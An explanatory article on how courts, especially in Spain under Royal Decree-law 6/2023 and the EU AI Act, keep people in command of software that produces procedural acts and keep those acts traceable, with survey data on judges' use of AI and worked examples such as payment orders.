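# Human command and traceability of automated acts in court proceedings

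## Procedural acts and the software courts use to produce them

A procedural act is a step in a court case that has legal effect, such as admitting a claim, serving a notice or giving judgment. For most of the history of courts, a person produced each act. Courts now also use software to calculate deadlines, sort incoming appeals and draft rulings. Lawmakers and judicial councils have responded with rules that keep people in command of the software, which means that people decide whether, when and how a court uses it and can override it. Many of these rules also require traceability, so that someone can later reconstruct the steps that led to an act. The most explicit rules are in Spain's Royal Decree-law 6/2023, which the government issued in December 2023 under its power to legislate in urgent cases.

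### How a case is built from procedural acts

Debt collection is a simple example. In Spain, a creditor with an unpaid invoice can ask a court for a payment order. A court clerk (*letrado de la Administración de Justicia*), the legally trained official who runs procedure, checks the papers. If the debtor is a consumer, a judge reviews the contract for unfair terms. The clerk then has a notice served on the debtor, who has twenty working days to pay or object. Payment ends the matter, and an objection turns it into a contested case. If the debtor does nothing, the clerk closes the procedure and the creditor can ask the court to seize money from the debtor's wages or bank account.

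A debtor who does not respond in time loses without any hearing on whether the debt exists. The time to respond starts when the court serves the notice, so a mistyped date or a notice sent to an old address can do as much damage as a wrong judgment. Serving a judgment likewise starts the time for appeal, and a party who miscounts it usually has to accept the result. The law therefore attaches safeguards to these steps, even though they look clerical.

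Different officials are responsible for different acts. Judges decide the dispute and anything that affects a person's liberty. The Spanish clerk admits claims that meet the formal requirements, sets dates and certifies what happened at a hearing, but a clerk who thinks a claim should be refused must pass it to the judge. Prosecutors bring criminal charges and request measures such as detention before trial. Other countries divide these duties differently. In the United States, a court's clerk does mainly administrative work, and the "law clerks" who work for a judge are research assistants who can't issue anything in their own name. Parties also perform procedural acts, such as filing a claim or an appeal, but the rules on automation in courts mainly cover officials' acts.

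Many of the documents produced in a courthouse have no legal effect. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses an AI tool. He gives it the filings in a case, and it produces a timeline of events and of each side's claims. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weak points in a plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided the outcome. The timeline has no legal force, and the draft has none until he issues it. Both can still influence the ruling he issues, and a litigant reading it may be unable to tell that they existed.

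### Rules written in advance and systems trained on data

The oldest kind of court software follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. A deadline calculator, for example, takes the date of service and the type of act, counts forward the number of days the law allows, skips weekends, public holidays and the month of August (which does not count for most civil deadlines in Spain), and returns a date. The same inputs always produce the same date, so if the programmer forgets a local holiday, some deadlines in that town will come out a day short until someone finds and adds the missing entry. The mistake is easy to explain once found, but it can affect many people before then.

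What a rule-based program can do depends on how the court stores its information. CEPC's *Inteligencia artificial y justicia* (2025), a dossier from a Spanish state research centre, reprints the part of the decree-law's preamble on this point. Its drafters wanted courts to store facts as separate items of data in common formats. A program can use a date directly if it has its own field, whereas a person would first have to read it from a scanned letter. The drafters' examples of what this makes possible include calculating deadlines and automatically checking whether a company is insolvent, using its tax number and the type of proceedings.

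Other systems learn from examples. Developers collect past cases with the right answer for each, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until its outputs match those answers reasonably well. The model then processes new cases. Brazil's Supreme Court built a system of this kind, VICTOR, to help it handle the thousands of appeals it receives. According to the consultation draft of UNESCO's guidelines for courts (UNESCO, 2024), VICTOR makes it easier to identify appeals that meet the "general repercussion" requirement, under which the issue must matter beyond the parties. Nobody could write that test as a short list of instructions. The drawbacks of a learned model are that no single line of code accounts for a given result and that the model will get some share of cases wrong even when it works as its developers intended. A court can estimate that share by running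 the model on cases whose answers it already knows, but it cannot tell from the estimate which future appeals the model will get wrong.

Generative AI belongs to this second family. The systems that matter most to courts are large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model builds its reply piece by piece, predicting at each step which continuations are likely given all the text so far. The same method can summarise a file, translate a witness statement or draft a judgment.

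Generative AI also produces what engineers call hallucinations. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), distinguish two forms. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text the model was working from, as when a summary gives the wrong date for a contract. An extrinsic hallucination adds something false or impossible from outside that text, such as a precedent that does not exist. A reader can catch the wrong date by going back to the file, but has to search a case-law database to catch the invented precedent. By 2024, UNESCO had noted reports from the United States, South Africa and Brazil of rulings or lawyers' filings that cited non-existent decisions.

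One procedural act can involve more than one kind of software. CEPEJ suggests using generative AI to extract names, dates and amounts from documents and place them in templates. If the AI extracts the wrong date and a court then enters it into a deadline calculator, the deadline will be wrong even though the calculation is correct. To trace the error, someone would need to know that two programs were involved and what data passed from the first to the second.

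Calling software "artificial intelligence" does not determine which rules apply to it, either. The definition that CEPC takes from the European Commission's expert group covers both systems that use symbolic rules and systems that learn a numerical model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is narrower. Its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so a simple deadline calculator would fall outside the Act. The calculator can still produce an automated act under the Spanish decree-law, because an act counts as automated when no person is involved in the individual case, whatever technique the software uses.

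### How far courts use these tools

The first widely cited figures came from a UNESCO survey that began in 2023 and grouped judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff together. Of those who answered, 93% were familiar with AI and 44% used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% had received guidelines or training from their organisation. Because the group included lawyers in private practice, the 44% is a poor guide to how many judges used these tools.

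In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed the members of its cyberjustice network, which links officials from Council of Europe states, about the use of generative AI in courts. Of the 43 states it approached, 33 replied. About 46% of respondents confirmed that courts used generative AI. Of these, 74% mentioned off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT or DeepL, and 52% mentioned tools tailored to the courts; respondents could pick both. The most common uses were summarising documents and other editorial help, and no respondent reported using generative AI to estimate the outcome of a case numerically. The 46% may not rest on one answer per state, since 15 of 33 states would be 45% and 16 would be 48%. A "yes" could also mean anything from one pilot project in a country to a licence for every judge.

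The high share of off-the-shelf products conflicts with CEPEJ's own guidelines, which favour customised systems on infrastructure that public authorities control. One reason is that a general chatbot may send case data abroad or reuse it for training. Another is that it has no link to verified legal databases.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 502 US federal judges, chosen at random from a list of 1,738 and contacted in December 2025. Of the 112 who responded, just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the listed tools. Legal research was the most common purpose (30%), followed by document review (15.5%). Judges used products built for lawyers more than general chatbots. With so few responses, the 60% figure has a margin of error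 of about nine percentage points. More than three-quarters of the judges contacted did not reply, and Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge that interest in AI, or discomfort about admitting to using it, may have affected who did. Rodriguez, the Texas judge with the AI-made timelines, co-wrote the survey.

Brazil appears to be much further along in using AI. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026), published on 2 December 2026, reports on a survey of 1,041 judges by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts. Of the judges surveyed, 84% said they used AI at work, and 67.3% of those users drafted procedural documents with it. Systematic disclosure is rare, at 5.5%, and 62.1% never tell anyone that they have used AI.

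In Brazil, 94% of judicial bodies used AI in 2025, compared with 55% of executive bodies, according to a national survey reported in Agência Brasil's *IA está presente em 6 de cada 10 órgãos públicos federais* (2026). *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), an inventory by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), lists 157 projects in 43 courts, and 82 of the projects use generative AI. Most projects support judicial work, and automating procedural workflows is a prominent use, according to the minutes of a December 2025 meeting (CNJ, 2025). The minutes also record that courts rarely share their tools, so a litigant may encounter different software in each court.

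These surveys counted different things (professionals, states, judges, institutions), so together they do not show a trend. They do suggest that AI drafting can leave less for the judge to do than AI research does. A judge who uses AI for research, the leading use in the American survey, still has to write the ruling, while one who starts from a generated draft, as most AI-using judges in the Brazilian survey do, can make it an official act by signing it. Surveys about AI probably also understate how much automation courts use, because an official who relies on a deadline calculator every day may not think of it as AI.

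### The main legal instruments

The rules were adopted over a little more than seven years. In December 2018 CEPEJ adopted its European Ethical Charter on AI in judicial systems, a non-binding statement of principles. Spain's decree-law followed on 19 December 2023 and revived much of two bills that had lapsed when parliament was dissolved that May. In June 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which classifies systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a concrete case. These systems are subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. Brazil's council approved its Resolution 615 in February 2025 and issued it in March. The resolution lets courts build or buy their own tools. The regional news site Itabira Online reported that it also allows judges to subscribe to a chatbot themselves if their court offers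 none, within the council's risk criteria. CEPEJ and UNESCO each issued non-binding guidelines in December 2025. CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* presents UNESCO's text as a reference point for national rules, with room for local differences. In 2026 the General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges, added Instruction 2/2026 on their use of AI.

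When a program miscounts a debtor's twenty-day period, the debtor faces several practical questions. Who had the power to stop the court from using the program, or to overrule it? Does the law allow software to take this step alone, or did an official have to approve it? If an official approved it, was that a real decision, and how often do people notice when a machine's suggestion is wrong? What did the court have to record about the calculation, and can the debtor's lawyer see and use the record? How does the court undo everything that followed from the wrong date, and can the debtor insist that a person redo the work?

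## What it means for a human to be in command

The phrase "human in command" covers both the power to stop a court from using a program and the power to overrule the program's result in a single case. Different people may hold these two powers. The phrase came into EU policy from outside the courts, through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), where employers, trade unions and other civil-society groups advise the EU's lawmakers.

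### Origin and definitions

The EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish edition of its opinion on AI, recommends a "human-in-command" approach in which machines remain machines and people can keep control of them at all times. The committee adopted the opinion on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The opinion also calls for decisions about which choices people may hand to AI and when a person should or must step in. It uses the phrase again when discussing work, where it says employees should help develop the systems they will work with so that they keep enough autonomy and control. A judge who receives a drafting tool from a ministry is in much the same position.

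Catelijne Muller, a former lawyer and the committee's rapporteur for the opinion, argued in the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence* that, beyond having technical control of AI, people should be in command of "if, when and how" they use it. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports her view that people should make high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help, and that a machine could make other decisions only if a person could explain the machine's reasons.

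In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission described three approaches to human oversight, which the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page lists as human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. Under the group's definitions, a human is in the loop if a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought often impossible or undesirable. A human is on the loop if people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it once it is running. A human is in command if people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its legal and social effects, and decide when and how to use it in a particular situation. That can include not using the system, setting how much discretion its users have, and overriding its decisions.

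A judge who reads each draft before signing it is in the loop, and a clerk who watches automated notices go out is on the loop. Neither is necessarily in command, because the judge may have no say in whether the tool produces drafts, and the clerk may have no way to stop the notices.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists the abilities that people overseeing a high-risk system must have. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with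 a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". For a system that drafts and sends payment orders, a safe halt would presumably have to leave a clear list of the orders already sent.

The Act requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26, as summarised in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), requires the deployer, which here would be the court or the authority that runs it, to assign that oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. On that paper's reading, article 14 requires only that a human can override the system, not that one is present. The Commission took a similar line in draft guidelines that were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. Under them, a developer cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by placing a person between the output and the decision if that person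 cannot overturn the output.

Courts do not have to comply with any of this yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For the administration of justice, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

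Much court software will fall outside article 14 even then. In examples published by the European Commission, tools that assign cases by workload, look up delivery addresses, dispatch documents or check court fees are ancillary. Article 14 therefore does not require a stop button for the address tool, even though a debtor can lose a case because of a misaddressed notice. The Commission classes a tool that drafts payment orders as high-risk, even where nobody disputes the debt. A tool that recommends whether a claim is admissible is also high-risk, even if court staff review its output later, unless it makes only technical checks.

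The Council of Europe set out an older and looser version of command in the fifth principle of CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018), "under user control". Professionals in the justice system should be able, at any moment, to review the judicial decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from it where the features of a particular case justify doing so. "User" also covers the litigant, who should learn in plain language whether the tool's solution is binding, what the other options are, and whether AI processed the case at an earlier stage. The charter mainly addresses software that predicts outcomes from past judgments. Judges in Europe hardly used such software at the time, although the courts of appeal in Douai and Rennes had tried one product for three months in 2017. The principle does not require a way to stop the system,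 and a system could satisfy most of it by giving only non-binding advice.

Spain's rules for judges put more weight on what the judge does. *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, adopted in January 2026 by the country's judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, opens its list of principles with "effective human control". Judges must exercise control that is real, conscious and effective, and no system may operate autonomously to take judicial decisions, assess facts or evidence, or interpret and apply the law. A separate principle of non-substitution forbids using AI to replace the judge in those tasks. The two principles overlap, but they rule out different failures. A judge who signs a draft without reading it has not exercised effective control, even though the system never acted alone. Recital 61 of the AI Act is closer to non-substitution.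 Under it, AI may support a judge's decision-making power, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

### The institution and the judge

Institutions and individual judges exercise these powers at different levels. An institution chooses a system, authorises it, audits it and can withdraw it. A judge decides whether to use an authorised system in a given case and what to do with the output. Control can be strong at one level and weak at the other. In Brazil, judges may sometimes subscribe to a chatbot themselves, which gives them more choice but gives the institution less chance to test the product first.

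In Spain, the justice ministry, or the regional government where a region has powers over justice, supplies most court software. Under the rules of the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, judges may use only AI systems that these administrations or the council itself have supplied, with one exception. A judge may use an outside chatbot for study or preparation, such as translating a foreign article, if all the material comes from open sources. Judges must never enter case data into it, and a judge who breaks the rules may face liability under the law on the judiciary.

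The council also audits the systems that the administrations supply and checks their quality. This division of labour dates from a June 2024 policy of the committee that coordinates electronic justice in Spain, which includes the ministry, the regions with powers over justice, the prosecution service and the council. Under the policy, only the council may audit systems that affect judging. The policy also describes monitoring as collecting the data that the algorithms generate and analysing it for bias, errors and unwanted behaviour.

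The instruction does not specify when an audit must take place or what happens to a system that fails one. The council could presumably tell judges to stop using the system, but the ministry runs it. A draft bill that the government approved in March 2025 may fill part of this gap. The Consejo General del Poder Judicial had asked in October 2024 to become the market surveillance authority for AI in the courts, and the bill would give that role to the council's data-protection directorate. Under the AI Act, such authorities can order a system that breaks the rules to be taken off the market.

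This matters for judicial independence because a justice ministry belongs to the executive, and the state is a party to many of the cases that judges decide. A ministry that chose which precedents a drafting tool retrieves in tax appeals could affect far more rulings than a minister who interfered by telling a judge how to rule on one appeal, and it could do so without giving anyone an order and perhaps without meaning to. Under the Spanish instruction, AI results must not condition a judge's freedom of judgement, directly or indirectly. A judge can apply that rule to a draft on the screen, but is unlikely to notice that the tool has left out a precedent. Somebody would have to test the system across many cases to find a pattern of omissions, so it matters that the auditor is the judges' own council.

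The 2025 CEPEJ guidelines are less settled on who should control the technology. Paragraph 33 allows either judicial authorities or government bodies to control the infrastructure, and lets suppliers take part when courts buy commercial models. Paragraph 67 puts all technology and data under the exclusive control of the judiciary. A country whose ministry runs the court servers could therefore follow paragraph 33 and breach paragraph 67. The provisions on leaving a system are easier to apply. Courts should be able to change suppliers without losing functions, verify algorithms and training data through continuing audits, and return to their previous systems if generative AI does not objectively improve the service. For the most advanced uses, they should have a rollback plan before they start. These provisions matter because a court that has lost the staff or skills to work without a tool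 cannot really withdraw it, even if its contract allows it to.

Some legal scholars think courts are likely to expect too much of individual judges. In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) considers what would happen if courts met their AI Act duties by making each judge who uses a system responsible for overseeing it. After assessing judges' skills, motivations and biases, Banks concludes that the task is too big for them alone and proposes another way of involving them. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) also argues against leaving responsibility solely with judges, who may lack full control over the systems, and favours dedicated oversight bodies that would combine human design with human review.

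The list in article 14 supports them. Any judge can override a draft, but noticing that a tool has begun to understate interest in one type of contract requires data from many courtrooms, and a judge normally sees only the cases in one. An oversight body could collect that data, but if it sat inside the ministry, the independence problem would return.

### Three test cases

Suppose a court's case-management system drafts every payment order and displays the draft as soon as the judge opens the file. The judge can rewrite or discard any draft but cannot turn the feature off. The judge is in the loop and controls the ruling. Under the 2018 Charter that might be enough, since the draft binds nobody. Article 14 is harder to apply, because it refers to deciding not to use the system "or" otherwise disregarding or overriding its output, and a ministry could argue that overriding is sufficient.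 The expert group's definition suggests that it is not, since a person in command decides when to use the system.

The difference also matters in practice, because a judge who would have liked to read the contract with fresh eyes already knows the tool's answer. The pressure to accept that answer grows if the judge must explain a rejection in writing but can accept the draft with a click. For that reason, CEPEJ would not require judges to justify departing from an AI proposal, and would have designers avoid making models as persuasive as they can. Both measures make a draft easier to reject, but whoever configured the system still decides whether to show it. At this level, the institution rather than the judge is in command.

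A judge might be able to turn the tool off at any time but leave it on and sign its drafts unread. This judge still has every power in the expert group's definition. The provider may also have complied fully with article 14, which requires it to enable people to oversee the system, because the judge was able to do so. But if the tool misreads an interest rate, the debtor owes the wrong amount under a judge's signature. EDPS (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU institutions, calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and this judge's involvement has none. It also falls short of the Spanish instruction, since control over an unread text is neither real nor conscious. At least for rulings, command therefore requires that the judge actually use these powers to some extent.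 How much a judge must do before a draft becomes a decision is a question about validation.

The hardest case is a clerk who supervises thousands of automated acts and sees only those the system flags. A system might send 10,000 notices a month, 100 of them to the wrong address, and flag 300 for checking. If 60 of the flagged notices are misaddressed, a diligent clerk can correct those 60. The other 40 misaddressed notices go out without anyone looking at them. Even a clerk who makes no mistakes might never learn of these errors, and 40 people may lose their chance to object.

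This is human-on-the-loop oversight. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it depends on the person staying vigilant, which people find hard to sustain, and on a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. An old address gives no such signal, because nothing about it looks unusual. The EDPS's list of mistaken assumptions about automated decisions includes the beliefs that systems will hand control to people in atypical situations and that human operators have the authority to decide.

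Requiring the clerk to approve all 10,000 notices would not help much. Checking every decision is the strongest form of control, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that it degrades into rubber-stamping at high volume. The paper instead recommends layering oversight according to the stakes. A court could approve the notice system as a whole and review its results, have the clerk monitor the daily run, and require a person to check each notice that is for more than a certain sum or addressed to a vulnerable debtor.

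The clerk would be in command, or at least share command, if the clerk could also inspect a random sample of unflagged notices, change the rule that decides what gets flagged, and halt the run. Without these powers, whoever wrote the flagging rule decides which errors a person sees. In Spain, the judicial council's instruction does not give clerks these powers, because it applies only to judges, and clerks belong to a corps under the justice ministry. Article 14 would not grant them either, because the Commission's examples treat sending documents as an ancillary task.

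### Who turns the tool on

The CEPEJ guidelines are mixed on whether a judge can keep a tool switched off. Under paragraph 43, judges should not need to perform any specific operation to activate the system, and procedural law should determine its use in advance. But paragraph 57 gives judges a right to opt out of receiving AI suggestions, and paragraph 58 adds that AI outputs are never binding, "nor shall their use be mandatory".

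The argument in paragraph 43 is based on certainty and consistency, and it has some merit. If each judge chooses whether to use the tool, two creditors with identical claims may have judges who differ in whether they work from an AI draft, and neither creditor may know. A law that named the proceedings in which the tool runs would let everyone know beforehand. It would also prevent a judge from switching the tool on only when its answer seemed likely to be welcome.

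The paragraphs can be reconciled, but only barely. Procedural law could require the system to run in every payment-order case, and a judge who had opted out would not see the result. Paragraph 58 fits this reading if "their use" means use of the outputs rather than the systems. Where the provisions conflict, the judge's choice has the stronger claim to prevail, because paragraphs 57 and 58 belong to the part on fair trial and judicial independence, while paragraph 43 appears among operational advice on training. Paragraph 58 also uses "shall", where paragraph 43 uses "should".

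The guidelines also do not deal with the pressure that an opt-out can create, although paragraph 57 is about direct and indirect pressure to follow AI recommendations. A judge has to take a step to decline the drafts, and court managers can count who does. In a court that tracks how many cases each judge closes, a judge who works without drafts may look slow and feel pressed to turn them back on. The guidelines leave open whether a judge opts out once for all cases or again in each one.

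Spain has the opposite default. Under article 57 of the decree-law, the system may generate a draft only at the user's will, and the user must be free to change all of it. The Consejo General del Poder Judicial repeats the rule for judges, so no draft should exist until a judge asks for one. However, a judge might opt in once to receive drafts in all payment-order cases, and later drafts would then appear as automatically as under paragraph 43. The wording does not settle whether each of those drafts is still generated at the judge's will. Requiring a separate request in each case would be the safer reading, because the judge would then have considered, however briefly, whether the case was suitable.

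For drafts of rulings, the Spanish default leaves the judge more in command, but with some loss of consistency. CEPEJ's argument for automatic use is stronger for tools such as hearing transcription, where every party benefits from the same treatment and the software does not suggest an outcome.

Neither approach gives the litigant a choice, although the 2018 Charter did. Its fifth principle gives litigants the right to object if AI has processed their case before or during the proceedings, so that a court hears the case directly. CEPEJ's later guidelines guarantee access to a human judge and let the parties know which parts of a ruling AI helped produce, but they do not repeat the right to object. The Spanish instruction has no equivalent either, so a debtor who would prefer the judge to work without a draft cannot insist on it.

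## Which court acts may be produced without a person

A draft ruling has no legal effect until a judge adopts it. Spanish courts may also use software that produces official acts without anyone approving each one. The decree-law limits this to acts that need no legal interpretation. These acts are often hard to identify, and scholars disagree about who may write the software and to whom the resulting act should be attributed.

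### Automated, proactive and assisted acts

Article 56.1 defines an automated act as a procedural act that an "adequately programmed" information system produces without needing human intervention in each case, according to the consolidated text in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado. People still choose, build and test the system beforehand.

Under article 56.2, court systems must make it possible to automate procedural steps and simple dispositive acts that do not require legal interpretation. A dispositive act settles something, such as whether a case is closed. The article gives six examples:

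- numbering the pages of a case file
- sending a case to the archive once the procedural conditions are met
- generating copies and certificates
- generating the court's registers
- checking that a representative has authority to act for a party
- declaring a ruling final under procedural law

The words "among others" leave the list open.

A wrong declaration of finality is more serious than a wrong page number because it can deprive someone of an appeal. To declare a ruling final, a program needs three facts: when the court served the ruling, when the time for appeal ran out and whether anyone appealed. If the system holds all three as data, the program only has to compare them. But if the losing party never received the ruling because it went to an old address, someone has to decide whether service was valid, which is a legal question. The same act can therefore be simple in most cases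 and need interpretation in a few, and article 56 does not explain how a system should identify the exceptions.

Proactive acts, under article 56.3, are automated acts that the system starts by itself. The system takes information that a public body holds in a file for one purpose and uses it to generate notices or direct effects for another purpose, in the same file or a different one. The article gives no example, but a death in the civil register might trigger a notice in a lawsuit against the person who died, so that the court would not have to find out by chance. But an error in one database could also spread to proceedings that the official who made it knows nothing about. The people in those proceedings would not have asked for the act, so they might not be looking out for it. The article requires proactive acts to comply with the law, and the committee that coordinates electronic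 justice is to help identify suitable ones with other administrations.

In an assisted act, the system generates a full or partial draft of a "complex document" from data. Under Article 57.1, algorithms may produce the draft, which may serve as a basis or support for a decision. An automated act has legal effect as soon as the system issues it, whereas a judge, prosecutor or clerk must validate an assisted draft. The court can use software to prepare an act that requires legal interpretation, but a person has to adopt it.

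### Acts that need no legal interpretation

*Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas* (Julià-Pijoan, 2026) is the most detailed study of these provisions. Julià-Pijoan traces the limit on interpretation to article 117 of the Spanish constitution, which reserves judging to judges, but finds the decree-law too vague to show how far automation can go. He therefore turns to administrative law, where Spain has had rules on automated acts for longer, including a 2003 tax law that allowed them.

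Administrative law usually limits automation to acts that involve no discretion. Several regional laws are more precise and allow it only where the authority applies objective criteria that a program can handle as parameters, with no subjective assessment. From these laws, Julià-Pijoan derives two conditions for court acts. The legal rule must state all its criteria, and a programmer must be able to turn each one into something a computer can check. When both conditions hold, the system checks whether the requirements are met and reaches the same result a person would have reached.

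Discretion, however, differs from interpretation. An official has discretion if the law lets them choose between several lawful outcomes. A rule needs interpretation if its words do not settle how it applies to the facts. A clerk who must admit every claim with "sufficient" documents has no discretion but still has to decide what counts as sufficient. A test based only on discretion might let a program make that decision, while article 56.2 should not. The condition that the rule state all its criteria in full removes much of this difference, but many rules of procedure would not meet it.

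Julià-Pijoan concentrates on acts in which a court applies the law and sets aside clerical tasks such as page numbering. He says the justice ministry is working to automate the handling of payment orders, pardons, reviews of disability measures and passengers' claims against airlines. His own three examples are harder than the ones in the statute.

In the payment-order procedure, the court first checks that the creditor is claiming a sum of money, that the debt is due and payable, and that documents support it. Julià-Pijoan regards this as a formal check, because the court does not weigh the evidence. A program could do it, and the demand for payment could follow directly from the filing.

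"Due" and "documented" are difficult to apply because they are legal terms. Suppose a borrower has missed two instalments and the lender claims the whole remaining loan of €9,000. The two instalments are clearly due, but the rest is due only if the contract validly allows the lender to demand everything at once, and someone has to read the contract to find out. Similarly, an unsigned invoice proves that the creditor wrote it, but whether it documents a debt depends on how much evidence the court requires.

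If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can go on to seize wages based on this check alone. One could argue that the court is not deciding whether the debt exists, since the debtor can still object, but this helps only debtors who do object. Julià-Pijoan's description also leaves out the judge's review for unfair terms in consumer cases, which plainly involves interpretation. So a direct step from filing to demand could work, at most, for non-consumer debts.

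A programmer can avoid interpretation by making the program check less. The claim form could have a field for the date the debt fell due and a space for an attachment, and the program could confirm that the date has passed and that the creditor has attached a file. These checks would need no legal judgement, but the program would accept an unrelated file as proof of the debt, which a clerk who opened the file would not. Replacing the clerk with this program would lower the standard creditors have to meet, even though the law had not changed.

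Eviction for unpaid rent is the second example. The program would verify the lease, the evidence of non-payment and the form of the claim, and the court's order to the tenant could follow in milliseconds. Non-payment is hard to verify because there is no payment record to attach, so in practice the program would record what the landlord asserts. A clerk usually knows no more than that at this stage, so automation loses little on this point. But a clerk might notice that the lease is for a different flat, or that the bank statement in the file shows the payment. These details matter because a tenant who fails to respond in time can lose their home without a hearing.

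The strongest example is divorce by consent. The spouses file a petition, an agreement on the terms and some certificates. A program could check that the papers are complete and immediately set a date for the couple to confirm the agreement, at least where there are no minor children and no court has restricted either spouse's legal capacity. The spouses agree on the outcome and must appear before the divorce is granted, so if the program has accepted the wrong certificate, someone has a good chance of noticing. In a payment-order or eviction case, there may be no appearance unless the defendant responds. Whether a person will look at the case later may therefore be a better guide to safe automation than how simple the check looks.

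Courts could also automate only part of the step. A program could issue the demand where a claim fits a narrow pattern, such as a single signed invoice between two companies, and pass all other claims to a clerk. The pattern would have to be strict, because a claim admitted by mistake harms the debtor, while an unnecessary referral to a clerk only delays the creditor.

### Whether article 56 allows AI

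Julià-Pijoan argues that article 56 covers only deterministic software, which follows rules written in advance. If he is right, a Spanish court may not use a trained model to issue an automated act, however simple the act is. Article 56 does not mention AI, so he infers this limit from its wording, its history and the duties that come with it.

Julià-Pijoan starts with the phrase "adequately programmed". In a strict sense, programming means writing instructions of the form "if X happens, do Y", whereas developers train a machine-learning model on data. Article 57, on assisted acts, refers to data, algorithms and generated documents, which sounds more like AI. He thinks the difference in wording is deliberate.

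The difference in wording proves little. A deadline calculator also runs an algorithm, and article 57 provides only that algorithms "may" produce the draft, so a fixed template would also qualify. Article 58, which Julià-Pijoan does not address on this point, also weakens the argument. It sets common requirements for automated, proactive and assisted acts, and it refers to the "programming" of the systems behind all three. Since that includes the systems he takes to be AI, the phrase "adequately programmed" can hardly exclude AI by itself.

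His historical argument is better. The definition in article 56 largely repeats one from a 2007 law on electronic access to public services, which predates today's AI. The 2015 law that now governs automated administrative acts refers more broadly to electronic means. The drafters of the decree-law had this newer wording available but used the older one. They also narrowed it. The 2007 definition covered procedural steps and dispositive acts in general, while the decree-law allows only simple ones that need no interpretation. This change suggests that the drafters thought about the wording rather than copying it out of habit. They narrowed the category by type of act and added nothing about the type of software.

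Julià-Pijoan also relies on the duty in article 56.4 to ensure that people can trace and justify automated acts. He sees a conflict between this duty and AI because many AI systems, especially those using deep learning, are opaque. This is probably his strongest argument, but it does not apply to all AI. A lawyer can read every branch of a small decision tree on one page, even if the tree is a model trained on past cases. With an opaque model, a court can record the input, model version and output, which makes the act traceable in a limited sense, but it may be unable to say why the model gave that output. This is a serious defect if the model decides whether a claim is admissible, but it matters much less if the model detects blank pages in a scan, because anyone can justify the result by looking at the page.

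He has two further concerns about principle. Procedure should be predictable, but an AI system may behave differently as it takes in new data. A system that adjusts itself would also take over part of Parliament's role in setting the rules of procedure. Courts could address much of this by freezing a model after training, so that it changes only when someone installs a new version. Even then, nobody could be sure how it would treat a document unlike those in its training data.

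Systems that combine AI with fixed rules are harder to classify. Suppose AI reads the invoices in a payment-order system and fixed rules then decide whether to issue the demand. A foreign supplier files a claim on 20 March with an invoice due on "03/04". The debt fell due on 4 March if the supplier writes the month first, but is not due until 3 April if the supplier writes the day first. The AI's reading of the date therefore determines whether the debtor receives a demand.

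Julià-Pijoan's position on such systems is not entirely clear. He would prefer the term "computerised act", partly because it could cover rule-based tools that work together with AI, for example to recognise documents. Yet he reads the current article 56 as limited to fully specified, deterministic technology, and a system that uses AI to read the invoice is not deterministic from start to finish. Applying this requirement only to the final step would avoid the problem, but it would allow almost any AI to be used at the reading stage. It would be safer for the creditor to confirm the extracted date before filing, so that the rules apply to a fact for which a party has taken responsibility. If a clerk confirmed it instead, a person would be intervening in the individual case and the act would no longer be automated.

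His reading of article 56 is cautious and defensible, but the text does not require it. The limit on interpretation probably matters more in practice. It stops a court from using either a rule-based program or a language model to judge whether a contract term is unfair. A complete ban on AI would be easier to enforce, but it would also exclude harmless uses such as splitting a scanned file into separate documents.

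### Writing code as a form of lawmaking

Julià-Pijoan accepts that turning a legal rule into code means interpreting it. That is compatible with article 56.2 if the article excludes interpretation only in individual cases. Lawyers and programmers decide once whether an unsigned invoice is enough, and the program applies their answer to every creditor. If a clerk gets the point wrong, the mistake affects only the cases that clerk handles, and a colleague may take a different view, whereas a mistake in the program is repeated in every court that uses it.

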